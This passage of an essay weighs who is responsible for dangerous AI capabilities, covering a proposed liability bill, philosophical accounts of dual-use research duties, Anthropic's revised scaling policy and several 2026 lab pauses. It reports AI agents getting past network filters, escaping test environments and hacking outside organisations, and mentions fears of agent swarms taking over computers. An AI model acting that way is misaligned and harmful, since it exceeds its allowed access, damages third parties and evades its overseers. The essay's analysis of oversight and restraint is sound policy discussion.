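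The next day Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. People who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would be liable too. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". But an AI agent's developer is normally a company, which can't go to prison, so the threat of prison would depend on tying the offence to a person.

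The bill had not passed by 9 November, when the law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), pointed out that contracts were instead shifting responsibility to customers. One of the biggest AI providers had updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract can settle who pays, but it wouldn't protect the provider's executives from prosecution.

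After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the head of any frontier lab would struggle to claim that he had no reason to know what such agents can do. He could still argue that his lab's safeguards were reasonable, but to decide that, a jury would have to examine the choices of the people who built, tested and approved them.

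## What does a researcher owe when no body exists to decide?

Prosecutors can ask who inside a company approved a dangerous release, but some dangerous discoveries are made where nobody has the job of asking such questions. Suppose a postdoctoral researcher at a university is studying small AI models that anyone can download. She finds a way to train one, using about $500 of rented computing, to break into computer systems nearly as well as the models frontier labs keep behind safeguards. The method fits on a page. No law requires her to report it, and no agency takes such reports. Her university's ethics board reviews experiments on people, and she hasn't done any. Her paper is almost ready, her contract ends in the spring, and her supervisor hasn't seen the result.

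The researcher has no authority to settle whether the world should have this method, but she must decide what to do with the paper. Philosophers disagree about how much of the missing body's work she is responsible for doing.

### The same duty as everyone else

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) starts from the duty not to be reckless or negligent, which people have whatever their job. A reckless person knowingly takes an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person takes one they should have noticed but didn't. Her example is someone who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer. The damage next door is his fault whether he knew the fire might spread and lit it anyway, which is reckless, or never thought of it, which is negligent.

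Scientists have often claimed an exemption. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that any artificial limit on what scientists study was "unthinkable". Heather Douglas compares this with the position of a defence lawyer, who does not have to report past crimes that his client tells him about. But the lawyer's exemption depends on a rigid system in which other people have the job of uncovering crime, and science has no such system. Knowledge is also not so valuable that it overrides everything else, since parents would not hand over their children for chemical testing to obtain it.

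Scientists could ask somebody else to take on the duty for them, but she thinks they would lose nearly all control over their work. An ethics board examines a project at one stage. Many of the choices that matter come later, when a scientist adjusts a method or decides how to interpret odd data, and they may not show in the published paper. Anyone who took over the whole duty would have to follow the research at every stage, with the power to change it, and she doubts that such a system could run at all. So scientists must either carry most of the duty themselves or give up their autonomy. They are also often the only people who can see the danger. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere, a possibility it is hard to imagine an outside overseer thinking of. One of the physicists, Hans Bethe, worked on the problem and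 concluded that such a reaction was impossible.

On this account the postdoc isn't negligent, because she has noticed the danger. She would be reckless if she published the method without good reason to think it would do more good than harm. She doesn't have to abandon the subject, though. Heather Douglas thinks most research should continue, with changes in how people do it. For example, the postdoc might publish the finding that small models can learn to hack but leave out the method.

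One weakness of the test for negligence is that it can excuse researchers when their whole field has the same blind spot. The test asks what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen. Heather Douglas thinks this is easier to establish for scientists than for most people, because they constantly discuss one another's work. But the drug-company researchers whose AI models designed thousands of probably lethal molecules had never thought of that misuse. If their colleagues hadn't either, the test would excuse them all.

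### Leaving misuse to somebody else

Many scientists have thought that they need not concern themselves with how others use their results. Thomas Douglas calls this view scientific isolationism in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014). Oppenheimer said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin, commenting on a magazine story about cruise missiles, said that the use and misuse of knowledge was a matter for politicians, engineers and technologists.

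Isolationism differs from the view that governments should leave scientists alone, though people often confuse the two. A scientist can believe in complete freedom from the state and still wonder how to use that freedom, as the postdoc does. We expect a company that sells household chemicals to consider whether its customers are making illegal drugs with them. Scientific knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so Thomas Douglas thinks isolationists need to explain why we shouldn't expect the same of scientists.

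The best explanation he finds is a division of moral labour. A lawyer argues for his client and leaves the courts to reach a just verdict. A shopkeeper may cut his prices to drive out a competitor, because the government regulates the market for the common good. Scientists could likewise pursue knowledge while a public body assessed how people might misuse it. That body would use people with security training, avoid duplicate assessments, and often be able to judge a whole type of research at once.

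Thomas Douglas replies that even under an ideal division of responsibility between scientists and regulators, scientists should still make a quick check when the risk is clear and severe, and that nearly all the cases that trouble people are of that kind. He also argues that scientists can't assume doing their own share is enough when regulators aren't doing theirs. He found that in 2014 ethics committees generally looked at how scientists did their experiments and ignored what others might do with the results, while most funders considered only the good uses.

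He doesn't say how much of the missing share they take on, and it depends on which part of the work is missing. A public body would have assessed the danger, made a decision on everyone's behalf and enforced it. The postdoc can make a rough assessment, but she can't enforce anything on other researchers and has no more right than anyone else to decide for them. A defence lawyer in a town whose judge and police have fled doesn't become the judge, but he can no longer keep his client's crimes to himself on the grounds that somebody else is investigating them. Likewise, the postdoc can't publish and leave the consequences to a regulator that doesn't exist. She has to hold the method back at least until she has assessed it, and then try to pass the decision to people better placed to make it.

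Even if another group will soon find the method, a researcher who holds back could gain time, as the bird flu pause did. Thomas Douglas argues that because discoveries build on one another, even a short delay in one area may slow several others. A researcher may also refuse solely to avoid complicity, as Glover's chemist could.

### Sharing the duty out

The duty may belong to a group rather than to a single scientist. Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, objects that Heather Douglas treats a scientist's reasoning as separable from the scientist's group. Conscientious people can do harm by following the standards of their field. Politi thinks responsibility belongs first to research groups, whose members can divide the work among themselves.

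Politi builds on two earlier accounts of how scientists should look after knowledge itself, for example by not giving up on a good hypothesis too soon. Will Fleisher and Dunja Šešelja imagine twelve children swept out to sea, with three parents on the beach. Each parent has time to save one child by swimming, but any two of them could save all twelve with a boat. So each has a duty to recruit the others, and once they have joined forces they have a duty to rescue the children together. Politi objects that a scientific field is much bigger than three parents, and many of its members know little about the danger. Each may also feel that joining in would make no difference, which philosophers call the problem of insignificant hands. And it isn't clear whether the recruiting should fall to a postdoc with an article due at the end of the month or a world-famous professor.

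Suppose, as an invented example, that five other groups are close to finding the hacking method, and a joint delay is worth having if at least three agree to it. If each group independently has a 30% chance of saying yes to a postdoc it has never heard of, she has a 16% chance of getting at least three. If each has a 60% chance of saying yes to a professor they all know, the chance rises to 68%, so her best first move may be to convince the professor.

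In Kristina Rolin's account, particular people have particular duties. Everyone on a beach ought to help a drowning swimmer, but if they all jump in, more people may drown, so the job goes to the lifeguard. Politi points out that a lifeguard has training and a recognised post, whereas Rolin doesn't explain how scientists would get their roles. A scientist with a large following online may be a poor choice to speak for the field. He also worries that once one person has the duty, the others will stop thinking about it.

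Politi's solution is for a research team to give some members special duties while the rest keep what the philosopher Stephanie Collins calls membership duties, which are to check that those with special duties carry them out and to act if they don't. A team could write these duties into a policy at the start of a project and revise it as people join. Few teams seem to work like this. Some hire an ethicist and leave the ethics to that person. In *Who ought to look towards the horizon?*, Politi (2024) studied a Norwegian project building an AI tool to predict how drugs would work in individual blood cancer patients. He reports that senior scientists tend to think about a project's implications while junior ones do the experiments.

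The postdoc should therefore take her result to her supervisor and the rest of the team. If someone there has the job of assessing misuse, she has a duty to make sure they do it. If her supervisor dismisses her concern and tells her to submit the paper, she still has to act. But a team of six can't decide for the world any more than she can. Politi focuses mainly on how teams can steer research towards socially useful ends, and he leaves the prevention of harm largely to professional codes and ethics committees. He admits that these may miss some harms from new technologies, and her ethics board would miss this one.

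### Strangers who ought to organise

The people who could deal with the postdoc's discovery together include rival researchers, companies that release small models, security engineers and officials, who don't belong to any one group. In "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held argued that even strangers can share the blame for failing to act. They can be to blame for not doing something they obviously should do together, such as overpowering an attacker in a subway carriage. When it isn't obvious what they should do, they may still be to blame for not organising themselves to decide.

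The postdoc's case is the less obvious kind, because it is unclear whether the right response is to publish a warning, build defences quietly or suppress the method. The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid, who develops Held's idea, argues that strangers can be jointly to blame when they know what they should be doing together, even if they aren't organised. On that view, the other researchers in her field aren't yet to blame, because only she knows about the method, but they begin to share the responsibility if she tells them.

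Collins (2013), in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, argues that when a rescue needs a group and there isn't one, each person has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once the group exists, it has the duty to carry out the rescue. Until then, on Collins's account, nobody seems to have that duty. A crowd can't have it because only something that can make decisions can have a duty, and an individual can't have it because nobody can have a duty to do what only a group could do.

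In a later example of hers, which Politi discusses, five sunbathers see a swimmer drowning. Two must drag a motorboat into the water and hold it while a third starts it, and two more must be on board to pull the swimmer in. Only Laura knows anything about rescues, so she gives each person a job and they save the swimmer. Nobody elected her, but the others follow her because she knows what to do, and they can change the plan if she turns out to be incompetent.

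Like Laura, the postdoc knows something the others don't, but she knows only the danger, not the remedy. She can't announce it publicly, because someone may want to use the method. She could tell a few people what the method does without telling them how it works, and offer to hold it back if they will do the same with theirs. *Beyond individualism* (Collins, 2019) argues that individuals have a duty to signal this sort of willingness to coordinate.

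In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2005) starts from people's connection to a problem, in this case clothing sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and several layers of contractors could separate a shopper from the woman who sewed the shirt. Young wants to keep the ordinary idea of blame, which she calls the liability model, for people such as a factory manager who has workers beaten. But retailers and shoppers help to keep the system going just by following its normal rules. On her social connection model, they share a responsibility to change it even if they have done nothing blameworthy, and they can meet that responsibility only by acting with others.

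Researchers don't all owe the same amount. In a longer version of the essay, Young (2006) asks how much power each person has to change the system, how much they gain from it (privilege), how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to organisations they could use (collective ability). Young was writing about injustice, not dangerous inventions, but her questions fit a world with nobody to report dangerous AI methods to.

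| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The postdoc** | Small, except over her own result | A publication, perhaps a job | About the same as anyone's | Her team, a professional society |
| **A company that releases small models** | Large | Customers and reputation | Mixed, since new rules could cost it money | Trade bodies, lawyers, access to ministers |
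| **A hospital with old computers** | Small | Little | Very strong | Hospital associations |

The company owes the most towards setting up a reporting body. The hospital owes something too, even though it is a likely victim. Young makes the same point about sweatshop workers, who know the conditions best and have the most to gain from changing them, though they may need outside support.

The postdoc's part in creating a new body is small. But at the moment only she can release this method, so she isn't like one shopper among millions. If she publishes it and criminals use it against the hospital, investigators could trace the harm to her paper. Young's social connection model therefore fits the postdoc's part in creating the body, and the liability model fits what she does with her discovery.

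### Is it too much to ask?

Scientists are busy, and few went into research to set up regulators. Young concedes that nobody can work on every injustice they are connected to. But the check that Thomas Douglas asks for is quick. If researchers spent ten minutes per paper asking whether the result could help someone do serious harm, a field that publishes 2,000 papers would spend about eight working weeks in total. He suggests they could use simple rules of thumb, for example that research with obvious uses in war is more likely to end up in weapons.

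The heavy burdens fall on the few researchers who do find something dangerous. If the postdoc holds back her best paper, she may not get another job. Other people could reduce that burden by paying her or protecting her credit for the discovery, as Szilard and Breit proposed for physicists in 1940. Anyone who benefits from her restraint should be willing to help. A new body could also take over the most expensive work. Collins argues in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* that the obligations of states, businesses and other organised groups are never too demanding, so a state can't excuse itself on the grounds that too much is being asked of it, as an exhausted postdoc can.

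If nobody helps her, the objection has some force. Asking her for a few months' delay seems fair. It is much harder to argue that she must keep quiet for good and lose her career while five other groups get closer to the same method.

### What she can't know

Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, think scientists are generally bad judges of how dangerous their results are. The danger often depends on matters of national security, and some of the relevant information may be classified. Scientists also need publications to advance their careers, and journals have their own reasons to publish. When *Science* accepted a paper on rebuilding the 1918 flu virus, a US advisory board voted unanimously for publication, but the editor said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

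Evans and colleagues conclude that governments should be able to restrict publication in extreme cases, such as an easy recipe for something as deadly and contagious as smallpox. They also warn that repressive governments routinely call their opponents' speech dangerous, so the censors need oversight too.

This is a good reason to want a public body, but the postdoc still needs to know what to do without one. She knows better than any official what her method does and how easily someone could improve it, but not which criminals are looking for one like it or whether defences against it already exist. A security agency might know those things but not how the method works, so neither could make a full assessment alone. (The agency might also want to keep the method for its own use.) Thomas Douglas proposes a specialist agency that scientists could consult about likely uses, which would combine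 both kinds of knowledge.

Until a body exists to decide, the postdoc's ignorance is a poor excuse for skipping the assessment. Thomas Douglas draws a comparison with a government deciding whether to let companies sell weapons to rebels in a civil war. Nobody can predict where the guns will end up, but few people would say that the government may therefore ignore the question. Ignorance is a better reason for choosing steps she can reverse. If she waits three months and learns that the method was harmless, she has lost only that time, whereas she can't take back a published method if she learns that a criminal gang had been looking for exactly that.

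### Carrying on in the meantime

Someone who accepts a duty to help build an institution can satisfy it with little effort. He can sign open letters calling for a regulator while continuing to do what the regulator would forbid, and feel better about doing it than he did before. Young's model seems especially open to this problem because it sets blame aside. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes a related objection, that her model plays down the guilt of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush and so voted to continue the Iraq war.

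Young sets blame aside because people who feel accused tend to make excuses or accuse somebody else, and she wants them to organise. She also keeps the liability model, so people who join a campaign can still be blamed for harm they do in the meantime. Heather Douglas's duty not to be reckless also applies, whether or not a regulator is on the way.

The beach examples make this easy to miss, because nobody in them is adding to the danger. The parents looking for a boat crew aren't also pushing children into the water, but a postdoc who campaigns for a reporting agency while making her hacking method cheaper and more reliable is doing something like that. If nobody will help with the boat, each parent can still swim out and save one child. Similarly, the postdoc can still withhold her own method if no other group agrees to a delay.

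She can defend continuing some of the work. She may need to run the method again to test a defence against it, or to convince a company that the problem is real. It would help if she decided in advance what she will and won't do, and told someone outside her team. She could promise not to make the method cheaper and to contact the companies whose models it works on within a month. She could also set a date, perhaps six months away, to reconsider her decision about the paper. If by then she has written to nobody and the method costs $50, she was using her support for a regulator as an excuse to carry on.

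## What can the head of an AI lab decide alone?

The head of a frontier lab can hold back a model that thousands of people helped to build, whereas the postdoc with the hacking method can hold back one paper. But the lab head may think this pointless if rival labs would carry on. In February 2026, Anthropic gave that reason for withdrawing a promise to pause. Later that year, several labs, including Anthropic, stopped or delayed work without waiting for others, which is some evidence against that argument.

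### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for dealing with catastrophic risks. The policy described rising levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would need. If the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

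Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause dangerous AI development. In version 3.0, the company explains that it had previously tried to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, but that the risk to society depends on all developers. It argues that if one lab paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports.

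Some promises still hold whatever rivals do. Anthropic says it will keep its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons at least as strong as before. Every three to six months, it will publish a report on the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. It will get an outside review if a report covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and the public version leaves out a lot. It also publishes goals for security and alignment (making models behave as people intend), though it calls these "not hard commitments". Most of this requires the company to explain itself, and very little of it requires the company to stop.

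The promises to delay are in an appendix, and they depend on what competitors do. Anthropic currently defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The last row of the table follows from the other three and isn't stated in the policy.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
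| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Rivals are close, and at least one of them is careless | Nothing about delay |

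The last situation is probably the usual one. Amodei says that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and one careless competitor is enough to cancel the second promise. That promise would also achieve little if every lab made it, because no lab would have to improve its safeguards until all the others had. As in the stag hunt between two labs, they could all keep their word by being careful or by doing nothing.

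The policy puts one useful limit on the lab head. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final word on whether a risk report is adequate and what the company may do next. But if their case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. So Amodei and one of his employees can't decide on their own to go ahead because somebody else would do it anyway. In April Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July, kept an appendix on competitors.

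The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments and would release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He still preferred this to keeping the old promise on paper and quietly breaking it. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answered expected criticism by saying that the company could always revise the policy and had even warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post called the change "massive" and argued that if the promise had always depended on other labs, Anthropic could have said so.

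The commenter's argument is stronger. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are racing ahead, because that is when a lab gives up the most by pausing. Anthropic gave readers fair warning that it might change its mind, but it withdrew the promise just as it came to expect those conditions.

### What the labs held back

Two labs had voluntarily delayed models before Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. In October Amodei wrote that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted by a critic of his in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026).

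The other delays came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

| Lab | What it held back | When and for how long | What it followed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | August, two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack | Training time shortly before a major launch |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Announced 31 August, several weeks | Break-ins by Claude during tests | Training time |
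| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Late September, until it was confident of new safeguards | Agents getting past their limits | Progress on its strongest models |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Concerns among its own researchers | A new product |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January, at least six weeks | No incident | Part of any lead, and the time of well over 100 staff |
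| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research on successors | 14 days per model | Worry about AI building AI | The new model's extra help for two weeks |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later, so customers would hardly have noticed the pause.

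The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that got round a network filter during a training run on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) links it instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour.

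In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. A month later, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training environments.

In all these cases except Anthropic's last two steps, the lab had a selfish reason to stop as well as a public-spirited one. A company whose agents break into other firms may get sued, and customers have little use for a model that goes beyond its instructions. So a lab can stop by itself when a danger to the public is also a problem for the business. It is harder to tell whether a lab will stop when nothing has gone wrong.

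### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had voluntarily taken several steps on its own. He presented them as a start on following rules he wanted Congress to pass. The main step was to delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for the company's next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January to improve security and alignment, that no incident prompted the decision, and that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by then.

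Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

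Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where labs are so close. But a few weeks earlier, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had looked at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If Anthropic lost all progress for six weeks and worked at the doubled speed for the other 46 weeks of a year, it would still make about 77% more progress than in a year at the old speed. The actual loss will be smaller, since work on existing models continues while the next one is delayed.

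The 14-day rule is also modest. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work, and they can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, Anthropic loses less than three days' work at the old rate by waiting, compared with two weeks' work if the model would double the speed. So the rule slows Anthropic only a little now and would slow it more if AI became much better at building AI, which is when a wait would be most useful. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

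Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check any of this. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough and which research counts as safety work. The one piece of outside evidence is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October, in which the company had already told investors that it was delaying pretraining "for more than a month". Companies can get into serious legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus, and Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

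The same filing shows that the delay came five weeks before the essay, so it wasn't a response to the essay's publicity. In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but that is weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay, because funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day.

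### Did the other labs slow down?

Release dates from the autumn show no obvious slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between the middle of October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". The exception is OpenAI, which halted GPT-6.1 Astra for its own reasons.

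These dates are poor evidence about training, however. If a lab finished a model in August and released it in October after testing, its release dates would show no slowdown even if it had stopped all training in September. Anthropic's own delay won't show up in release dates until well into 2027, if it shows up at all. Labs can also use a model internally for months before selling it, and a lab that releases four small updates may be moving more slowly than one that releases a single much stronger model. The dates also don't show what labs would have released otherwise, since Google, for example, might have planned six Gemini models and released four.

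METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence because it used internal records, but it covered one company and compared that company with itself a year earlier. To find out whether rivals slowed down in response to Anthropic, someone would need to make the same measurements at several labs before and after the delay.

The evidence is clearer that labs copy each other's less demanding measures. Amodei promised in September to let in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access, and Altman said within hours that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei calls this effect a "Race to the Top". He says that when new employees join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 also supports him. One company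 published a policy that nobody had asked for, and within a few years parts of the idea were in law.

But competitors copied the frameworks without copying every promise, and even Anthropic eventually dropped the most demanding one. The same may be happening with access for evaluators. The labs have let them in, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators still can't see everything employees can, partly because the labs want to protect their trade secrets. A lab head can set an example alone, but other labs can choose how much of it to follow.

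### Amodei's case for acting together

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

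He hadn't supported calls for a slowdown in 2023 because he thought nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone much or to act by themselves, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones. Now there was plenty to study, and he thought labs could greatly reduce the risk if they gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels.

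He proposed three steps. First, each lab would let in embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not other labs did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wanted laws but thought they would take too long. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that in the meantime companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards".

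Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. Demis Hassabis, who was moving from chief executive to chairman of Google DeepMind, said the essay "points towards the right path forwards", though people still had to work out the details. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right". TimesLIVE collected all three replies.

Amodei's own figures help to explain why he wanted others to slow down too. He puts the gap between leading American labs at a few months, and their lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most. A lab that is three months ahead can stop for up to three months and stay in front. A six-week delay, like the one Amodei made alone, uses half of that. If all the American labs stopped together, they could stop for six to 12 months before Chinese labs caught up. The extra year or two that he thinks the world needs is longer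 than either pause, so it would require China to slow down as well, or the United States to slow China down by restricting its supply of chips.

It isn't certain how many labs would have to agree. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, those two companies could considerably slow progress at the frontier by themselves. Joliot overestimated the number of his competitors in 1939, and a lab head today could make the same mistake. But Google says its last Gemini model of the autumn ranks first on one index of coding ability, which makes a pact between only those two labs look less promising.

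Such a pact might also be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei asked for permission to coordinate. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want exemptions while they lobby for new rules. He did not name Anthropic.

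### The case for leaving it to each lab

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed with the others three days after Amodei's essay. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, reports his view that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and can do what is needed on its own. He argued that a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind, because users won't want agents that ignore their instructions, and that a lab whose models cause harm will have to pay for it. He said that Meta had put most of its computing power into products for users instead of pursuing self-improving AI, and that other labs could do the same.

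Using Muse as his example, he wrote, "We didn’t call for everyone else to do this before we would." The remark echoed a common complaint about Amodei, Altman and Musk, who had called for a slower pace without naming a model they would delay. In June, Tech Trenches had made a similar point about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did, calling it a promise the company would never have to keep because one rival would never slow down.

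The complaint was fair in September, and the release of Opus 5.5 ten days later probably strengthened it, but it is weaker now. OpenAI halted a named model before the end of the month, although it did so because of the model's behaviour and not to slow the industry down. Anthropic then delayed its next model without being forced to by an incident and without waiting for other labs to do the same. Its February policy would not have required a delay from a lab with close and careless rivals.

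These events also support Zuckerberg's main claim, since labs have the means to set their own pace and repeatedly used them in 2026. His explanation of their motives is less convincing. Customers may punish a lab whose agent wrecks their files, but Hugging Face wasn't OpenAI's customer, and the agents attacked it during the lab's own training and testing. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may even prefer the less careful lab. Customers also can't punish a lab for incidents they don't hear about. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Meta's own months of work on security didn't stop Muse from getting out onto the internet during a test and hacking another company, which Meta disclosed in August.

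Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that the labs use, was even more relaxed. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he advised AI companies to "run as fast as they can". He told CBS News that laws on cybersecurity and liability for damage already exist, and that courts should apply those first. He also worried that talk of doomsday would let companies escape the laws that now bind them.

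That worry is reasonable, because a company that has followed a new safety law may argue in court that it did everything required. Amodei agrees with Huang about this. He wrote in his November essay that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued, but he disagreed with people who think liability alone is enough.

Liability works best when a company can pay for the damage it causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the lab can't lose more than it's worth, so its expected loss is at most $5 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $10 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though this would prevent $50 billion of expected damage. Lawsuits are also slow. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18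 billion to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta didn't admit the claims, but if they were right, the threat of being sued had not prevented years of harm.

Huang could answer that no such accident will happen. He told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, and someone who thinks AI can do only ordinary damage has much less reason to want more than ordinary law. Amodei and Huang therefore disagree about liability largely because they disagree about how bad things could get. Zuckerberg's position is more awkward because he accepts that labs must sometimes slow down for safety but still expects self-interest to make them do so when necessary.

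### Choosing to fall behind

A lab head could also stop for longer than his lead and let a rival overtake him. The usual argument against this, which appears in Anthropic's February policy, is that a careful lab would then lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Amodei's later essays make that argument look weaker. In September he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, so a lab that stayed with its current models would still have plenty to study. In November he conceded in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. thezvi takes this as a reason for Anthropic to stop trying to be first.

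Being second would still hurt Anthropic a lot. Some customers and researchers would leave, and it would still have to pay for its computers. But it had just raised $81 billion by selling shares, so it was in no immediate danger of running out of money. Amodei may be right that a longer stop would do more harm than good, but that doesn't show that he is unable to make one.

In the November essay, Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't. He didn't make this depend on what rivals did. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong. Under the February policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Amodei normally have the final word on whether the company has assessed its risks properly.

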